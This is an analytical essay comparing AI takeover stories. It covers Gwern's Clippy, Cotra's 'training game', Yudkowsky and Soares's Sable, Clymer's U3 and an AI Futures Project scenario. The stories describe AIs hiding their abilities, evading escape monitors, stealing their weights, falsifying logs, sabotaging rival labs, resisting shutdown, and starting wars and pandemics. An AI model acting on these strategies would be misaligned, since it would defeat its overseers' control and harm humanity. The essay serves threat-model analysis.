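In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano described people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees", which together would be far more powerful than humanity. If humans then wanted to reverse the changes, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs as people, would be against them.

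All this assumes that AI spreads widely before it fails. *What failure looks like* concedes that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the stereotype, and the same problems would arise inside one laboratory. Christiano's disagreement with Bostrom therefore depends on how fast AI takes off. His ending also leaves many powerful AIs in place, and one of them might later subdue the rest.

### A lucky run and a slower giant

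*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) brought back the single winner. The story is meant to show a very fast takeoff using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment, HQU, and goes out to the bars. HQU trains AIs on an enormous range of games, texts and programming tasks, and gives more computing power to those that do well. At some point, one of them makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the improvements compound.

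HQU then reads an old web page about a treacherous AI called Clippy and notices that the description fits its circumstances. It puts the probability that it is Clippy at perhaps 0.001%. But an AI that seized the computers where its reward is recorded could set that reward as high as it liked, and even a tiny chance of such a large reward changes HQU's choices. It starts to favour what Clippy would do, such as learning to hack. Each such choice is further evidence that it is Clippy, so the probability rises.

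The AI escapes through a badly written web form. The escaped copy steals several hundred million dollars through a flaw in a cryptocurrency and spends it renting computers at $50 million an hour. It then finds a bug that gives it control of about a billion internet-connected devices powerful enough to be useful. Its many copies distract and discredit the researchers who might expose it, and they train a much stronger successor, which destroys humanity.

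Gwern gives this AI a real opponent, which neither Bostrom nor Tegmark had done. The opponent, LevAIthan, is a government model about 100 times the size of the HQU run. Its builders have divided it into parts that are each less able than a human and communicate only in text people can read and check. It notices strange patterns in markets and social media, works out what is happening, and tells its overseers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". They don't have the authority to do that, so they run the analysis again to make sure. During the second run, hijacked drones attack the building, and LevAIthan's own safety fuses cut it off from the outside world.

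LevAIthan loses because people have to check its work. Gwern refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a task speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If people do a fraction $h$ of the work at their usual pace, the whole task can go at most

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

times faster, however quick the machines are. When human checking is 5% of the work, the limit is 20 times. Clippy has no such limit, and it also overtakes LevAIthan in size. In its first week it uses about 100,000 times as much computing as the HQU run, or 1,000 times as much as a run on LevAIthan's scale.

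A government could have given LevAIthan more freedom and had a faster defender, but then it would have had a second AI that might turn on it. Gwern's story treats rivals more seriously than a story that just says they are months behind. The takeover still depends on a lot of luck. Nobody is watching the experiment at three in the morning, the alarms miss 50 terabytes leaving the company, and one bug opens a billion machines. Each of these events is believable, but it is unlikely that all of them would happen. Gwern did, however, offer the story as an aid to the imagination rather than a forecast.

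Luck also makes the lag hard to apply. MoogleBook is a giant company, but the HQU run was small by its standards and below the size developers had to report, so anyone watching only the largest training runs would have missed it. Yet if a modest experiment can produce such a jump, another company's might produce one soon afterwards. This problem doesn't arise in the story because Clippy completes its takeover within weeks.

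### Strength in numbers

A few months after Gwern's story appeared, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy argued that AI could defeat all of humanity combined even if it were no cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so once a company has trained a human-level AI, it can use the same machines to run many copies. Using estimates by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that the machines could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

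The copies could earn money to buy more machines, or do research that let each machine run more copies. They would need somewhere safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky called a headquarters. Human allies might rent servers for them, or the copies might stay on a company's own computers and pretend to work normally. From there they could develop weapons and recruit more allies. The following year, Wiblin and Harris (2023) interviewed him about the same possibility in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*.

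Karnofsky considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so a balance of power would protect everyone. He replied that this would not help if the AIs had goals different from ours and were willing to work together, because the balance that mattered would then be between all AIs and all humans. But he had assumed this cooperation at the outset, in order to ask whether such a force could win, so the objection still stands for a reader who doubts that the rivals' AIs would join the attack.

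He also thought a world with few AIs could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single AI that escaped there could copy itself with little competition for server space. Rival AIs can hinder an escaped AI just by occupying computers it could otherwise use.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra explained why such a population might turn on its owners after ordinary training. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks, and people score much of its work. Alex becomes a capable planner, understands how its training works, and learns that honesty does not always get the best score. Cotra imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score higher by keeping quiet about it. She called this strategy "playing the training game", and a model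 that plays it well passes every safety test Magma can devise.

Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research. They design better chips and improve their own software, and soon their managers can judge them only by crude signs such as rising profits. While people had firm control of the scoring, the copies' best strategy was to give people what they wanted. Now they can score higher by seizing control of the scoring and stopping humans from taking it back. If Magma catches and punishes an early attempt, Alex may learn to wait for a better chance.

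Some evidence from 2026 bears on the training game. That year, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. Cotra, announcing the results, wrote that the agents had developed a "universal cheat". The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, which is a much more limited aim than overthrowing their developer.

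Cotra assumed that AI companies would race each other, and expected that somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would push ahead and put pressure on everyone else to hurry. Her story follows one company and one model, which she called a simplification. She mainly expected slower progress and more division of labour between models.

Magma's lead could still become very large. Cotra supposed that the copies would produce decades of innovation in months. If they did 20 years' worth in 10 months, they would be working at 24 times the normal pace, and a rival three months behind would be six years behind in technology. But she also chose a training method that needed very few new ideas. That makes Alex's revolt look like a normal result of building AI, but it makes it harder to explain why only Magma has an Alex. A rival with similar funding could train its own a few months later, probably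 with similar faults.

### From better code to more copies

The change in the stories followed a change in the field. In 2014 it was natural to imagine that a machine might lack one crucial insight, and that whoever found it would get far ahead of everyone else. By 2022, developers were getting new abilities largely by training bigger models on more data, using published methods. Prometheus gains its first lead by spending a day rewriting its own code. Alex's copies gain power because a company has given them jobs, computers and an internet connection, so they have much less need to escape. Sotala had already listed competitive pressure among the reasons people might set an AI free.

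The AIs in these stories still improved themselves, as when Clippy trains its successor and Alex's copies do research on AI. But much of the winner's strength now came from the number of copies it could run, which depends on hardware, and rivals have hardware too. Suppose the leading company runs 300 million copies of its model, and three months later a competitor with half as many chips runs 150 million copies of an equally good model. Unless the leader has used those three months to get much further ahead or to stop the competitor, it now faces an opponent half its size.

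The copies also have to be on the same side. The 300 million copies of one model plausibly share a goal, but the competitor's 150 million come from a different training run and may not share it. Humanity faces 450 million AIs if both models are misaligned and join forces, but it faces 300 million and has 150 million on its side if the competitor's copies stay loyal to their owners.

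## How does Sable deal with rival labs in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies?

In most of the earlier stories, the winner's rivals either never appear or lose quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave them a larger part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Three chapters follow Sable, an AI that escapes from a company called Galvanic and sabotages other AI developers, but finds that it can't reach them all. Soon afterwards it starts a pandemic, partly because of the threat from competing AIs.

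Yudkowsky and Soares call the company Galvanic on the book's website. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on Astral Codex Ten before it went on sale, calls the company DeepAI but describes nearly the same plot.

### Sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs

When the story opens, Galvanic has just finished training Sable. The new model has long-term memory. It talks in English but does most of its reasoning in vectors of 16,384 numbers, and it thinks better the more machines it runs on at once. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's list of changes for its video version, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares comparing Sable running on many machines to 200,000 brains sharing memories, rather than 200,000 people talking to each other.

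Galvanic tries this out by running Sable for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the processors companies use to train and run their models. It gives Sable hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. Sable thinks a hundred vectors a second on each GPU, or more than a trillion over the night. If each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think as much.

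According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable puts about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to work on the mathematics and uses the rest to learn and to improve its own methods. After an hour it is thinking in a new way. Galvanic has trained monitors to notice when an AI thinks about escape, but they miss such thoughts in the new form because they learned to recognize them in the old one. Sable then realizes that it could get more of what it wants outside Galvanic's control.

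Sable has no direct connection to the internet. It knows that Galvanic will train it again the next day using gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights to favour whatever thinking came before good answers. Sable therefore repeats certain thoughts while it solves the problems, so that the training will strengthen those thoughts too. It solves a few modest problems and leaves the Riemann Hypothesis alone. Sable could prove the hypothesis, but a proof would attract more attention than it wants. A proof would also show every other lab that Galvanic has something far better than they do.

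The engineers are pleased in the morning and go ahead with the training, unaware that it will prepare Sable's future instances to work together, hide their abilities and follow the plan.

### The first rival is Galvanic's next model

A few days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. Instances on the customers' networks start coordinating and steal Sable's weights, an eight-terabyte file, from Galvanic. They get 2,000 GPUs through theft, fraud, blackmail or the misuse of machines in existing data centres. A central instance runs on these GPUs day and night, unmonitored, and directs the others.

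That is 1% of the hardware Sable had on the night of the test. Sable thinks better on more machines, so the Sable that escapes is probably much weaker than the one that planned the escape. It needs time to grow, and other companies can use that time to catch up.

Sable deals first with its own developer, Galvanic. Galvanic always distils its successful models, training a smaller and cheaper model to imitate the large one, so it is going to make a Sable-mini. Instances of Sable break into the company and overwrite Sable-mini's finished weights with weights of their own design, then alter the logs to hide the change. A Sable-mini made in the ordinary way might have had slightly different goals, or reported what the other instances were doing. Galvanic still looks like the leading lab, but Sable decides what it makes. Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten that Sable goes on interfering inside the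 company to make sure it builds only new and stronger Sables.

Galvanic then releases Sable-mini to the public, which lets Sable study and influence people worldwide. For two months the instances gather money and helpers. Some take remote jobs under false identities, while others befriend lonely people or run scams. Sable also promotes robotics research and looks for ways into biological laboratories.

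### The labs it can reach and the ones it can't

Competing AI development becomes Sable's main concern about five months after Sable-mini's release. Sable corrupts rival companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers, and introduces subtle flaws into chip manufacturing.

These methods suit an AI that has to stay hidden, because each kind of damage also happens without sabotage. Training runs fail, and researchers quarrel with their managers and leave. A lab that loses a run will look for a bug before it suspects an attack. Chip flaws are less targeted and could slow many labs at once, but Sable wants chips too, so it would have to know which ones to avoid.

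Sabotage buys time, and Sable has to keep buying it. Say a rival is four months behind and starts a new training run every six months. Spoiling one run puts it about ten months behind, but the next run begins on schedule. If there are ten such rivals, Sable must spoil 60 runs to hold them all back for three years. Even if each operation has only a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance of getting through all 60 undetected is

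$$0.98^{60} \approx 30\%.$$

An AI that did this sum would want a more permanent solution, and in the story Sable soon adopts one.

People might notice Sable sooner than the story assumes. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) objects that the rest of the world hardly changes while Sable gets stronger. Intelligence agencies detect its advanced cyberattacks but blame human hackers each time. Kraus finds such assumptions unrealistic today, and even less plausible once AIs reach Sable's level. He also suggests that companies could use cheap, fast language models to keep checking a stronger AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. The same objection applies to the sabotage, since a lab that lost two runs and a group of senior researchers in one season would investigate, with capable AIs of its own to help.

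Sable can't get into a few military AI labs, which keep their computers on air-gapped networks with no connection to the outside world. A flawed chip might in principle give it a way in, since even a secret lab has to buy its machines somewhere, but Yudkowsky and Soares leave these labs beyond its reach. This is their most interesting decision about rivals, because Sable has instances all over the world and people who do what it asks, yet it can't get into a disconnected computer. If one of these labs produced an AI as good as Sable, Sable's work over the previous months might be wasted.

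### How a pandemic deals with the rest

Sable can't kill everyone, because people still run the power stations and data centres it depends on. It looks for a way to weaken human control while keeping these running. According to SuperSummary, Sable concludes that it needs a disease that lets it choose whom to save.

Sable makes a specialist version of itself to design the disease, which spreads from a virology institute in San Francisco. The authorities arrest a researcher there, who says that his AI suggested the work. The logs show that his open-source model had repeatedly warned him against it. If the logs are genuine, an AI outside Sable's control gave the right advice, but this did not prevent the outbreak.

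The infection feels like a mild cold, but about a month later it causes several kinds of cancer. Existing drugs are in short supply and don't treat all of these cancers. Each patient needs an individual cure, which Sable-mini can propose after an hour's work on the patient's genome.

If there were 10 million suitable GPUs, each needing an hour per patient and handling one patient at a time, curing all 8 billion people would take roughly 800 hours, or about 33 days, even if the GPUs did nothing else. The cancers take about that long to appear, so using any GPU for another job would mean more deaths. In the book, people give every GPU in the world to Sable-mini. Researchers also halve its time per patient within a week, so people are improving Sable's software for it during the emergency.

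It makes sense that the hospitals all use the same model. Sable has spent months damaging rival labs, so a hospital that wanted another company's AI would probably find only a worse one.

Firewalls and air gaps can't protect the remaining labs from the pandemic, which can still infect their staff. AI researchers die in disproportionate numbers, because many attended a conference in San Francisco while the disease was first spreading. A lab may also lose its chips, since a government that needs GPUs for medicine can take them from its own military. Within six months, 10% of humanity is dead. With so many jobs empty, people stop resisting automation.

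The story's weak point is the claim that every GPU goes to Sable-mini. A defence ministry that suspected a biological attack would have strong reasons to keep its secret AI running, and could argue that its share hardly mattered. If the secret lab held 100,000 of the 10 million GPUs, giving them up would shorten the 33 days by about eight hours. A minister might well refuse to shut down his country's only independent AI for that. One such refusal would leave Sable with the rival it feared, if the lab could keep enough of its researchers alive to use the machines.

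A year after the first round of cures, the cancers return, and Sable-mini remains indispensable. In Alexander's summary, the virus keeps mutating, and society can only just keep up by handing work to AI as fast as possible. Factories build humanoid robots to replace the dead. Yudkowsky and Soares then address the reader directly, writing that after another year your AI doctor tells you that you have cancer.

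### The successor Sable is afraid to build

Sable looked into recursive self-improvement soon after its escape but stopped because it ran into the problem that had defeated Galvanic. Gradient descent would change its goals, and it was not intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand and keep them. An improved version with different goals would be a rival with all of Sable's money, machines and secrets.

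Peter Salib later defended this kind of caution in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026). He argues that an AI able to improve itself has much the same reasons as people to fear a more capable system, and will probably avoid making one. He allows that an AI might still improve itself if it were good enough at programming to do so but unable to see the danger, or if it had solved the alignment problem and could go ahead safely. Sable sees the danger at once but takes three years to solve the alignment problem.

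The versions Sable does make fit this caution. Sable-mini is a smaller model. The specialist that designs the disease is better than Sable at biomedicine, but Sable has "lobotomized" it so that it follows orders. In Alexander's review, Sable steers its developer towards stronger Sables but refuses to go all the way to superintelligence, so it apparently accepts modest improvements and fears only large ones.

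Sable deeply distrusted gradient descent, but it let Galvanic retrain it after the overnight run because Galvanic was going to do so anyway. It also only had to plant a few habits in the next version, which is easier than preserving every preference through a complete redesign. Still, Sable could not be sure that the model Galvanic released would want quite what it had wanted the night before.

Bostrom's AI improves itself first, so it is already far ahead of everyone else by the time it prepares its attack. Sable, out of caution, prepares and attacks before it improves itself. It therefore lacks a large lead during the months when it most needs one, which is why the other labs worry it so much.

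Sable also has to choose between improving itself quickly to stay ahead of the other labs and waiting because it fears its successor. An example with invented numbers shows how sabotage affects the choice. Suppose an improved version has a 30% chance of keeping Sable's goals and would then certainly win. Sable could instead wait three years for a safe method and hope that no other lab overtakes it in the meantime.

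| Yearly chance that another lab overtakes Sable | Chance of lasting three years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, if Sable leaves the labs alone | 22% | Improve now and take the risk |
| 10%, if Sable sabotages them | 73% | Wait |

Sable sabotages its competitors because it needs three years in which nobody else makes the breakthrough, which is a clearer purpose than wanting to be the only AI. If it left them alone, it would do better to gamble on a successor it couldn't trust, but slowing them down gives it time to be careful.

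### Three years after the laboratory

Three years after it emerged from Galvanic's laboratory, Sable comes to fully understand how its own mind works. It can now write a more intelligent version of itself with the same memories and preferences, and that version can write another. According to Alexander, the GPUs it has collected make this possible. The pandemic would therefore have helped Sable with both kinds of rival, by holding back the labs and giving it the computing power to make a successor it could trust.

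Sable soon becomes a superintelligence, and in about a week it develops factories the size of molecules. Machines built with them can double in number perhaps once an hour, so one could become more than 16 million in a day. Sable no longer needs human workers. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill everyone deliberately, but they say people might instead die as a side effect, for instance if waste heat from its power plants boiled the oceans.

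By this stage nobody on Earth can compete with Sable, and its only possible rivals are aliens. Sable's probes take over other star systems and may destroy life there before it can develop a civilization. Aliens who have built a superintelligence that shares their values would survive, but they could not expand into the galaxies that Sable had already claimed.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim for the story

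In a coda, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the details of Sable's story as speculation and only the ending as a prediction. It predicts that if companies and countries keep racing to build superintelligence, humanity will lose to it. The book compares this to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where a spectator can be sure that a human player will lose without being able to predict a single move.

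On the book's website, under *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they set the story in the near future partly because that was easier to write. They would have found ten or a hundred stories more convincing than one. They rely on the arguments in the first part of the book to make their case, and the story shows how those arguments might fit together.

The same page sketches other ways the story could begin. In one, AIs spread slowly through the economy without a sudden breakthrough, and people patch the faults as they find them, until one day the AIs could cut humanity out if they acted together. That version would have no leader and perhaps no sabotage. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore drop Sable's campaign against the other labs without changing their conclusion. Their page *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* defends the choice as both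 realistic and easier to write. Alexander objects that the ability to think better on more machines makes the plot unfairly favour a single AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares also slowed the story down on purpose. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The plot would then have gone straight from the opening of chapter 7 to the superintelligence of chapter 9, skipping all of chapter 8, including the sabotage, the military labs and the pandemic. A reader who finds those events far-fetched is objecting to a chapter that Yudkowsky and Soares regard as optional.

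The shorter version also has a difficulty. The slow Sable refuses to improve itself because it can't be sure of keeping its goals. For the fast Sable to improve itself, it would have to solve that problem overnight, fail to notice it, or be unable to refuse Galvanic's order. In the last two cases, the resulting superintelligence might have different goals from the original AI. If so, Sable would have lost to its own successor, and humanity would be no better off.

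Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would have obstacles to overcome. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they nevertheless call the company's carelessness one of the weakest points in the story, since it could have declined to connect so many GPUs. They consider the moment when Galvanic carries on despite the warning signs to be, in a sense, the point of no return.

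*Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* argues that if three responsible companies refuse to build a superintelligence, a fourth, less responsible one will build it. Sable is in a similar position, because it holds back from making a superintelligence it can't control but worries that somebody else will make one. However, it can break into most of its competitors and stop them, which Galvanic could not lawfully do.

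### One mind or many copies

In 2026 the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours released a retelling of the story on its YouTube channel, AI in Context. 80,000 Hours' announcement, *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), calls it "our spin on that scenario". The makers had about 40 minutes for the plot and the book's main arguments, so they cut a good deal. They also wanted Sable to be closer to existing language models, so their version reasons in tokens (words and pieces of words) and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread over all the machines. It also fine-tunes its own weights, whereas the book's Sable has to influence the training that Galvanic gives it.

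AI in Context say they made these changes to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough, without any major change in how AIs are built. They say the changes are not a criticism of the book's realism. This partly answers Alexander's complaint, because the story no longer depends on an invention that happens to favour one AI. It also makes Sable's lead harder to explain, because a competitor that already runs many copies of a language model may need only one good training run to produce its own Sable.

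In a comment on the makers' announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one viewer thought the video did not explain well what Sable did to stop its competitors, and asked whether it had spread the virus to gain power from the response and crowd them out. That is close to what happens in the book. Without the months of sabotage and the labs Sable can't enter, a disease that kills 10% of humanity and then stops getting worse looks arbitrary.

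The video replaces the book's single mind with many copies, but this difference matters less after the escape. In the book, Sable is a single mind on 200,000 GPUs for only 16 hours. After that, it too consists of instances on customers' networks, a central instance on stolen machines, and Sable-mini in use around the world. These act as one AI because they come from the same training and the central instance directs them. In the video, the copies are separate from the first night, so they depend on common goals and coordination from the start.

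Separate copies have to tell each other what they learn, and a monitor could intercept any of these messages. Their goals can also diverge if customers retrain them for different work, and one copy might come to value its employer's interests more than the plan. A single mind has no copies that could report it, whereas with 10,000 copies, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

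Sable's copies start from the same weights, so if one of them would keep the secret, most of the others probably would too. Fine-tuning makes the copies less alike, which increases the danger to Sable. In the book, Sable avoids large changes to itself for fear of creating a rival. The video's Sable does change its own weights, and some of its copies could become rivals unless they all receive the same change.

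## How do the shorter stories of 2025 and 2026 deal with rivals?

Sable spends months sabotaging other labs and still can't get into all of them. In the shorter stories of 2025 and 2026, the leading AIs have the same problem and solve it differently. Joshua Clymer's AI spreads because foreign governments steal it. In a piece of fan fiction about Sable, the second-place lab's AI wins. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in which three AIs divide up the universe.

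### An AI on both sides of a war

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Clymer (2025) imagined a model called U3 that improves largely by training itself and soon automates its developer's research. Some people worry about its goals and about reasoning they can't follow, but the company continues because it is racing other companies and countries. U3 has acquired goals of its own but pretends to cooperate. It becomes a superintelligence, takes over the company's computers in secret and sabotages the company's safety measures.

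Clymer discussed the plot with the podcast host Lukas Petersson in The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*. He explained that at this stage U3 thinks about 100 times as fast as a person and has compromised the data centre so thoroughly that human engineers would need six months or more to find and repair the damage. He doubted that any company would slow down for that long. A company with a three-month lead that stopped for six months would end up three months behind, so pressure from competitors protects U3 before it has acted against them.

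U3 escapes easily. The company has put it in charge of security, and it quietly stops guarding its own weights. Several governments steal the weights, which also leak onto the internet. Clymer described the result as a boss inside the data centre with lots of minions outside, all coordinating to gain power.

Each government that steals U3 carries it past its own defences and gives it computers to run on. The government also has a reason to hide the theft, so it will hide U3.

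U3 then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers. Suppose two governments each ask a stolen copy to interpret satellite images and intercepted messages. If both copies report that the other side is about to attack, both governments may mobilise, and each will soon have real evidence of the other's preparations. Kokotajlo once imagined an AI as strategic adviser to one faction in a world war, but that AI would need its faction to win, whereas an AI that advises both sides can succeed even if one of them loses.

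Secrecy would help U3 too, because two governments that can't show each other their evidence have little chance of discovering that the same AI made it up. In *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, Faggella talked with Clymer about where pressure from advanced AI might break institutions, including intelligence agencies, the military and the classification rules around them.

The war weakens U3's opponents but doesn't finish them. People still have soldiers, aircraft and satellites, and U3 has almost none. So it sets out to destroy as much as it can and then rebuild faster than anyone else. It releases engineered diseases, including mirror-life germs, whose molecules are mirror images of ordinary ones. Living things might have no immunity to them. Clymer told Petersson that biologists thought mirror life was at least ten years away, and he offered it only as an example of what a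 superintelligence might build. After society collapses, U3 expands from hidden industrial bases with the help of human collaborators. A few people survive in places it manages.

Clymer gave two reasons why U3 hurries throughout the story. The company might discover what U3 is and replace it, and other developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, might be training AIs that would be competitive within a few months. U3 can get into the computers of every government that steals it, but a lab that keeps training its own model remains a threat.

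Clymer supposed that U3 would need about four months to develop its weapon. At 100 times human speed, that is 33 years of thinking, and U3 runs many of its experiments in simulation to avoid waiting for real ones. But a competitor "a few months" away could finish its own AI in three, in time for that AI to help the defenders or attempt its own takeover. The war might destroy the competitor's data centres or persuade its government to spend far more on them.

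The plot also depends on the stolen copies staying loyal to one another, but Clymer argued in the interview that a model's goals may drift even when nothing in its training pushes them to. If a long train of thought has a small chance of causing a lasting change in a model's goals, enough thinking will probably cause one. U3's copies think for the equivalent of decades, on different problems, for governments that may retrain them. A copy that came to care about its host country would be a rival as clever as U3, and it would know all of U3's plans. The copies could watch each other for signs of this while they stayed in touch, though a war between their hosts would make that harder.

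The story shows roughly how Clymer thought an AI takeover would go if broadly human-competitive AI arrived within a year, but he didn't offer it as a forecast. In 2025 he put the chance of such AI within a year at about 30%, and the chance of a takeover at about 40%. Yet when Petersson asked whether two equally strong AIs might exist, one aligned and one misaligned, Clymer said he expected that, because so many people were building AI.

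He also thought an aligned AI could do a good deal to protect people. It could help one country sabotage another's AI programme, poison the training data or swap the model for a safer one, and it could watch biotechnology companies for signs that an AI was making weapons. Sable and U3 use much the same methods, but the aligned AI would use them against misaligned AIs. Nobody stops U3 in the story, so any such defender must have come too late or been too weak.

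### The second-placed lab wins

The fan fiction gives Sable an equal that it lacks in the book, a model called Able. It also gives Galvanic a competitor, Apex Innovations, which develops Able, has fewer good chips, and always seems to be one model behind. Apex learns from leaks that Galvanic is about to run Sable on 200,000 GPUs over a weekend. Its directors fear that if Sable solves a famous problem, nobody will fund Apex again, so they drop three months of planned safety work on Able and run it on 180,000 GPUs for 48 hours.

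If Sable's run lasts 16 hours, as it does in the book, Sable gets 3.2 million GPU-hours and Able gets 8.6 million. Able's developer is in second place and desperate, so it gives Able 2.7 times as much computing as Sable gets. At the start of Able's first long run, an executive also gives it three days of news and leaks about Galvanic and asks for a competitive angle, so Able hears about its rival from its own developer.

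Able overcomes the training that kept it helpful and harmless. It works out how to break into almost any computer and designs microscopic machines that can copy themselves. It also solves the easier mathematical problems, which delights Apex's investors. While both companies spend the next day arguing about what to ask their AIs, Able breaks into Galvanic and reads Sable's report.

As in the book, Sable worries that a more capable successor might not share its goals. Able only needs to keep Sable hesitating, so it decides to make the worry worse. It plants false error logs that seem to prove any successor will fail, along with philosophical puzzles about value and purpose.

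Sable notices the intrusion and watches without blocking it. It sees Able's plans, concludes that it has lost the open race, and decides to hide inside whatever Able builds. Able orders DNA from ten laboratories, grows its machines in ten capitals, and offers national leaders cures for disease in return for protection and access to sunlight, air and sand. Some countries refuse and prepare a nuclear attack on those that accept. Able prevents the war by taking control of every military and financial system on Earth for five minutes.

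Over the next ten days Able's processing power grows a millionfold, doubling about twice a day. An equally good AI that started growing three days later would be 64 times smaller while both kept up that rate. The two runs took place at the same time, so Apex's old lag hardly matters, and whichever AI is willing to grow first wins.

Able catches its rival, Sable, by moving Sable's hidden copies into a simulated network, where Sable believes it is still stealing computing power. Able tells people that they will be safe but may not build anything that could compete with it. The plot then branches. In one version, Galvanic's engineers try to run Sable's successor, so Able cuts the power and puts them into suspended animation. It then does the same to people who protest, until only its most loyal humans are awake. In the other, Able detects two alien AIs expanding through the galaxy and calculates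 that it needs about 45% of the galaxy to negotiate with them as an equal. It encloses the Sun to collect solar energy and freezes all life on Earth, intending to come back and revive it.

Much of the technology is close to magic, since Able's parts can talk instantly between stars, so the story doesn't help estimate how fast any of this could happen. It is more useful as a comment on Sable's caution, which works in the book but loses against an equal that doesn't wait.

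Able doesn't fear its larger versions as successors because it thinks of each one as itself grown bigger. The fan fiction never explains why Able is right not to worry, and this view may be more comfortable without reducing the risk. Able treasures the living things of Earth but ends by freezing them all, so it may have changed more than it noticed.

### A closer race

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In the original, the company OpenBrain dominates the American AI race. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. Steven wrote the new scenario during MATS, a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped him choose the events.

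Steven made two main changes. He narrowed OpenBrain's lead, because several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026 and he expected this to continue through 2027. He also let Agent-4 resist its shutdown. In the earlier story, Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", which Kokotajlo agreed was a flaw.

| Company | Its AI | Lag at the start of 2027 | What becomes of the company |
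|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, United States | Agent-4 | None; it leads | Has to sell most of its computing power to Elaris |
| Elaris Labs, United States | Elara-3 | One month | Becomes the centre of the American effort |
| NeuroMorph, United States | Neuro-3 | One month | Merges into Elaris |
| DeepCent, China | Deep-1, later Deep-2 | More than six months | Gets a stolen copy of Agent-4 and briefly leads |

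He kept the original dates because changing too much at once would have made the comparison harder to interpret, even though 2027 was not the group's median forecast for superhuman AI. He thinks events would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035 if takeoff were as fast. But he also made alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and AI more persuasive, so the lag doesn't fully explain the different ending.

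The three American companies are so closely matched that none wants to hold back a product that could pay for more chips. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medicine. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four patients die. Researchers find that it knew about the risk and didn't mention it. The public is furious, the government puts more of its people into the companies, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris devotes 7% and OpenBrain 3%.

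A closer race also produces a wider variety of AIs. Suppose each company has an independent 30% chance of aligning its best model. With three companies instead of one, the chance of at least one aligned AI rises from 30% to about 66%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI rises from 70% to about 97%. Steven was unsure whether this makes the world safer. In his scenario, Elaris builds on NeuroMorph's safety research and ends up with a mostly aligned AI, Elara-3. He admitted that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group.

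One AI Futures Project reader wanted the scenario to name real companies, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each behave differently in the lead, and the outcome might also depend on which companies came second and third. That seems right, because if the company one month behind had been another OpenBrain, the American government would have had a second dangerous AI instead of Elara-3.

### Agent-4 lets itself be stolen

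OpenBrain builds Agent-4 in September 2027. It is better than any human at AI research and far better than the top experts at hacking and biology. It knows that its long-term goals conflict with those of its developers. It first steers OpenBrain's research so that future models will be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company's rules. It thinks OpenBrain may well catch it, and it prepares for that. By the end of the month, a group of researchers is circulating a memo about its deceptive behaviour.

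Agent-4 could copy its weights to outside machines, as Sable does, but this would leave it with little computing power, no powerful ally, and no alibi if OpenBrain caught it in the attempt. It keeps this as a last resort and instead lets Chinese hackers steal it, which avoids all three problems. The hackers often try to steal OpenBrain's models, and Agent-4 does much of the company's security work, so it lets their next attempt succeed and covers their tracks without them knowing that they had help.

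DeepCent tells its own model, Deep-1, to study the stolen AI. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and it already handles the company's security, writes its training code and chooses its experiments. Deep-1 starts a few copies of Agent-4, evades DeepCent's monitors and talks to them, and the two AIs agree to cooperate. Steven compares the arrangement to a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of instances of both AIs work together throughout DeepCent's operations, so each AI depends on the other and neither can seize power alone. Agent-4's research insights improve Deep-1 so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

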